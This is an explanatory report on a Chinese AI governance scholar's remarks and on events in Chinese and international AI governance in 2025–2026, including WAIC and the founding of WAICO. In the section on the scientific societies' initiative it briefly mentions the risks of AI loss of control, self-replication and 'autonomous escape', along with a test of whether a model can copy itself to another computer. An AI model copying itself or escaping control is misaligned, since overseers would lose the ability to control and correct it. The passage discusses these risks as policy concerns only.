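The Melbourne forum ran from 26 to 28 November 2025. The host, the University of Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE), gives these dates in *AI, Society and the Digital Divide*. I-AIIG's write-up puts the launch on "November 27 (Wednesday)", but the 27th was a Thursday. The error probably arose because, according to the I-AIIG agenda, a public lecture took place on Wednesday evening and the opening ceremony followed on Thursday morning. The write-up's own date also varies. Tsinghua University's copy is dated 10 November, more than two weeks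 before the event, and I-AIIG's copy, *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025 Opens* (2025), is dated 8 December.

The news reports from Melbourne quote other speakers but not Liang. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore compared good regulation to seat-belt laws, which let people travel fast. He also noted that companies welcome regulation in public but often resist concrete proposals. The first remark could support Liang's claim that rules help industry, but the second suggests that many companies don't believe it.

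Liang's institute, I-AIIG, came closest to replying to Higgins and Concordia AI in *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025), a report dated Melbourne, November 2025. The report does not name Liang as an author and is much blunter than his articles. It describes global AI governance as busy but ineffective, with so many non-binding statements that they create "an illusion of action". Even the new UN panel and dialogue, which China's plan supports, can only advise. The report gives four causes for this ineffectiveness: rivalry between countries, officials who treat development and governance as opposites, technology that changes faster than rules, and the lack of a common measure.

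I-AIIG proposes regular talks on AI safety, even between rivals, and voluntary company pledges that outsiders can audit. It also proposes an index of how well each country governs AI. Comparable scores could show where governance is weak, attract funding there, and help governments make their rules compatible.

An index could make it harder for a government to sign a declaration and then do nothing. But it would not put anyone in charge of carrying out the Action Plan, and the US government might well reject scores from a university in Beijing. The institute would also have to be willing to mark China down. Its report criticises non-binding declarations in general but presents China's non-binding plan as an example of combining development with governance.

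## 2026: putting agreed principles into practice

Liang's reported remarks from 2026 are mostly about how to carry out AI governance, and nearly all of them date from two days in April. In July, WAICO became the first permanent organisation to result from China's proposals.

### The scientific societies' initiative

Sixteen Chinese scientific societies issued a joint statement on AI governance on 13 April 2026. All are affiliated with the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national umbrella body for such groups. Liang commented on the statement as an outside expert, and there is no report that he helped write it.

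According to Digital Watch, he said that governance was not keeping pace with the technology, capability gaps between countries were widening, and a broader consensus was hard to build. He had made much the same complaints in February 2025, but in 2026 he added that scientific societies had a responsibility to build consensus, define boundaries and offer solutions, as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026).

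Liang gave no example of a boundary, but the societies' text suggests some. *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the text lists loss of control, self-replication and "autonomous escape" among the risks of AI. Researchers could test for self-replication, for example, by checking whether a model can copy itself to another computer without help. A society could then ask its members not to release models that can. It couldn't stop a company that ignored the request, and the societies themselves want an international governance body under the UN.

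Scientists also disagreed among themselves. Xinhua reported that in late March CAST and several Chinese societies had announced a boycott of a leading AI conference because its organisers had barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing a US sanctions list. The societies' objection to "academic barriers" therefore referred to a current dispute. Their anger is understandable, but the ban and the boycott both leave Chinese and foreign researchers with fewer places to agree on boundaries.

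### Scenario-based governance

On 17 April, Liang gave the keynote at "Artificial Intelligence and China's Global Influence", an online conference I-AIIG ran with the Institut Barcelona d'Estudis Internacionals. According to I-AIIG, he said China's approach had become more institutionalised, scenario-based and systematic. "AI governance requires a dynamic balance between development and risk prevention," he said, and named data security, algorithm regulation and ethical standards as parts of the system.

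Under scenario-based governance, officials write rules for each use of AI, or "scenario", such as driving a car or reading a medical scan, according to what can go wrong there. Suppose a carmaker uses one AI model for both a voice assistant and help with steering. A misheard command may only play the wrong song, but people may die if the steering system misreads a lorry, so the regulator should demand far more evidence about the steering.

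Fan Hailong, who works for a Chinese vehicle-testing institute, described how this works on a panel that Liang chaired in July. According to China Economic Net's *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026), the checks begin with tests at the factory and continue through software updates and maintenance. Updates matter because they can change how a car drives after it has passed its test. The company also has to keep records that let investigators establish who was responsible for an accident.

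The method suits agile governance because a ministry can tighten the rules for cars without changing those for hospitals. It also suits Liang's view of AI's purpose. In a press interview featured on I-AIIG's website, he said that China defines AI as "an enabler to improve existing industry".

It works less well for systems without a fixed use. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, might write code, book travel and make payments in one afternoon, and each regulator would see only part of that. Rules for cars and clinics would do even less about the loss of control that Liang warned of in 2024, because the danger could arise in the model before anyone has put it to a particular use. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialist comments on the 2026 WAIC, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that China still concentrates on the safety of applications and imposes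 only modest requirements on the general models beneath them.

### Open source and standards with Europe

In the discussion at the Barcelona conference, Liang said that open-source development can promote inclusive innovation and global collaboration but requires stronger governance capacity. He had not mentioned that requirement when he commented on the Action Plan a year earlier. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block an abusive user or withdraw a faulty version. Once people have downloaded the model, the company can do neither, so users and their governments have to check it themselves. Many of the countries that could gain the most from free models have the fewest people able to check them.

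Free models can also be expensive to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced as the 2026 WAIC began, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) called it the world's largest open-source model. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than the computers in an ordinary school or clinic have. The World Internet Conference (2026) credited China's open-source sharing with "significantly lowering technological barriers for developing countries", but this is true only of the cost of obtaining a model, not of running it.

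Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told DigiChina that some observers doubted Chinese companies could keep publishing their best models, because training costs and the risks of release were both rising. She took Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC as a sign that China was not ready to give up open source, and she expected stricter testing before release. Such tests would help with Liang's concern, because a country with few specialists would at least receive a model that had already been tested.

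Liang said that China and Europe were "highly complementary" in autonomous driving and healthcare, and called for more dialogue on standards and governance practices. According to CEIBS's *Shaping the future*, a Chinese ambassador explained the same idea more fully at a business school event, saying that China leads in large-scale deployment and industrial applications, while Europe excels in research, advanced manufacturing and regulation.

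"Complementary" only partly describes the car industry, because Chinese and European carmakers compete for the same buyers, and the EU put extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024. A shared safety test would still help both, since each could sell in the other's market without repeating the testing. The two sides could build on the UN's existing regulation on automated driving systems, and I-AIIG lists a 2026 session on putting it into effect worldwide.

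Huawei's certification is a small example of a standard already being used across this border. In March 2026, the Swiss-based auditor SGS certified the company under ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certificate covers nearly 100 sites, China Economic Net reported. But it concerns how Huawei manages AI, so a European regulator would still need separate evidence that a particular product was safe.

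Liang also spoke at the conference about AI's effects on employment, young people's skills and the movement of talent between countries, but I-AIIG lists only the topics, not what he said about them.

### The I-AIIG forum at WAIC

Liang presented research and chaired a panel at I-AIIG's forum on 18 July. His institute organised the morning with John Higgins's International AI Governance Association and the new United Nations University hub. Huawei was co-organiser, according to I-AIIG's *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026).

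I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) calls the 2026 forum the institute's largest at WAIC to date, with more than 300 people attending in person and over 150,000 online views. That claim is doubtful, because the institute reported about three times as many online viewers for its 2025 forum.

Liang presented a series of studies on how China uses AI in education, finance, government services and transport. Five more volumes are in preparation, on subjects including energy and logistics. The series is useful groundwork for scenario-based governance, because officials need to know how people use a technology before they write rules for it. Foreign readers will learn most if the volumes cover projects that failed.

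Two other releases relate to what Liang said in April. Xue Lan presented a draft World AI Capacity Index, a version of the measure that I-AIIG had proposed in Melbourne. It covers 92 countries and shows large disparities in AI capability, and that development is outpacing governance in many places. This supports two of Liang's three complaints, although the evidence comes from his own institute. Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua's public policy school, launched a framework for assessing AI agents and classifying the threats they pose, which could cover some of the risks that single-sector rules miss.

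Liang then chaired the roundtable on how China can contribute to global AI governance. The reports do not quote him. Besides Fan on cars, the panellists described three things that other countries might copy:

- Gan Bin of Huawei wanted governance requirements standardised worldwide, so that companies know the rules when they build a product.
- Zhang Chao, an engineer at Tsinghua, explained the technology behind China's labelling rules. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry a visible notice and hidden data in the file, so that platforms can still recognise it after someone copies it.
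- Zhang Jian, a climate specialist at Tsinghua, talked about using green power for AI, saving water in data centres and managing hardware over its whole life.

Zhu, the fifth panellist, thought such methods could spread if governments borrowed selectively from China when drafting their own rules, or if countries wrote joint rules for problems that none can handle alone.

All five panellists worked for Chinese organisations, three of them at Tsinghua, so none represented the countries that would do the borrowing. Higgins told China Economic Net that developing countries may need digital infrastructure first, then the capacity to regulate, then skills. He thought countries that could not build a framework from scratch could adopt ready-made solutions that suited them. Jason Slater of the UN's industrial development agency saw a larger role for developing countries, saying their unsolved problems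 could provide the test cases for turning principles into practice.

### Two lectures and a quiet autumn

Liang's other recorded activities that year concerned ethics. On 18 June he moderated an online lecture on protecting digitised testimonies of mass violence, given by Susan Perry and Claudia Roda, who shared in the Beruniy Prize. According to I-AIIG (2026), they warned that convincing fakes also make genuine testimony easier to dismiss.

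On 5 August, Liang lectured young competitors on AI ethics, probably at the international AI olympiad (IOAI) in Astana, Kazakhstan, whose *Schedule* lists a 90-minute session that afternoon called "AI Ethics presented by UNESCO". There seems to be no public record of what he argued.

There is also no sign of a talk by Liang between September and early December. Reports from Wuzhen in November do not mention him, and I-AIIG does not appear to have reported on a 2026 edition of its yearly forum.

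### WAICO from proposal to founding

Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation (WAICO) in July 2025, and countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body outside the UN system. Its 29 founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

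Xi announced the new body at WAIC the next day. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and cooperation centres with groups including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Shared among roughly 130 developing countries, that is about eight training places per country a year. This will not close the capability gap, but others can check whether the promise is kept. Danil Kerimi, who sits on an oversight committee at the UN's intellectual property agency, made this point in CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), calling it "a real number, one that will have to be met".

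Liang had recommended that countries work within the UN, so it is awkward for him that WAICO is outside it. The scientific societies had also asked for a UN body only three months earlier. A group of willing countries can start sooner because it doesn't have to wait for nearly 200 governments to agree, and Guterres's presence suggests WAICO and the UN can work together. But Liang had complained of "exclusive circles", and WAICO will avoid the same complaint only if countries with different politics can join and have a real say. Golestan Sally Radwan of the UN's environment programme told CGTN she hoped for an invitation to take part.

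Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, wrote in August that little was known about WAICO or how it would fit into China's plans. WAICO could take on the Action Plan, but its founding does not settle who will carry the plan out.

### The critics and Liang's claims

The harshest criticism came from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published on the institute's commentary site, The Strategist, calls China's efforts largely self-serving. The article argues that China asks for openness because it still needs foreign chips, talent and research, and that it wants to export rules that ignore human and political rights. It also accuses Beijing of hypocrisy for objecting to American security controls while restricting rare earths itself.

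The charge of self-interest barely weakens Liang's case for open source, since a clinic can benefit from a free model whatever the supplier's motive. The charge about exporting rules is more serious, because Liang himself had said something similar in October 2025, when he wanted China to form "de facto norms" by supplying technology and standards. Schaefer likewise saw the popularity of Chinese open-source tools as a chance for China to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning China's whole set of AI technology.

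The risk to political rights depends on what the rules cover. Rules on what a chatbot may say affect those rights far more than a brake test does. Liang's examples for work with Europe, driving and healthcare, are lower-risk. The Strategist's article names no particular Chinese AI standard that would harm rights abroad, which weakens its warning.

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thought that China's offers probably carry more weight in countries without leading AI companies, which is most of them. But she doubted that Beijing would put its promises of diversity ahead of its political preferences. She gave the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data to depend less on Chinese models, and found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. Liang has also asked for AI that respects other languages and traditions, which would seem to include Taiwan's model.

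Some foreign specialists were more encouraged about loss of control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, quotes Xi's call at WAIC to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, told DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She wasn't sure that he meant what safety researchers mean by it, and thought the result might be more technical research or simply tighter control of the industry.

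Liang had raised the danger with CGTN more than two years before Xi's speech, arguing that a shared risk gave rivals a reason to agree. Lu reached a similar view from outside China, naming AI safety as one of the few areas where American and Chinese interests may begin to overlap.
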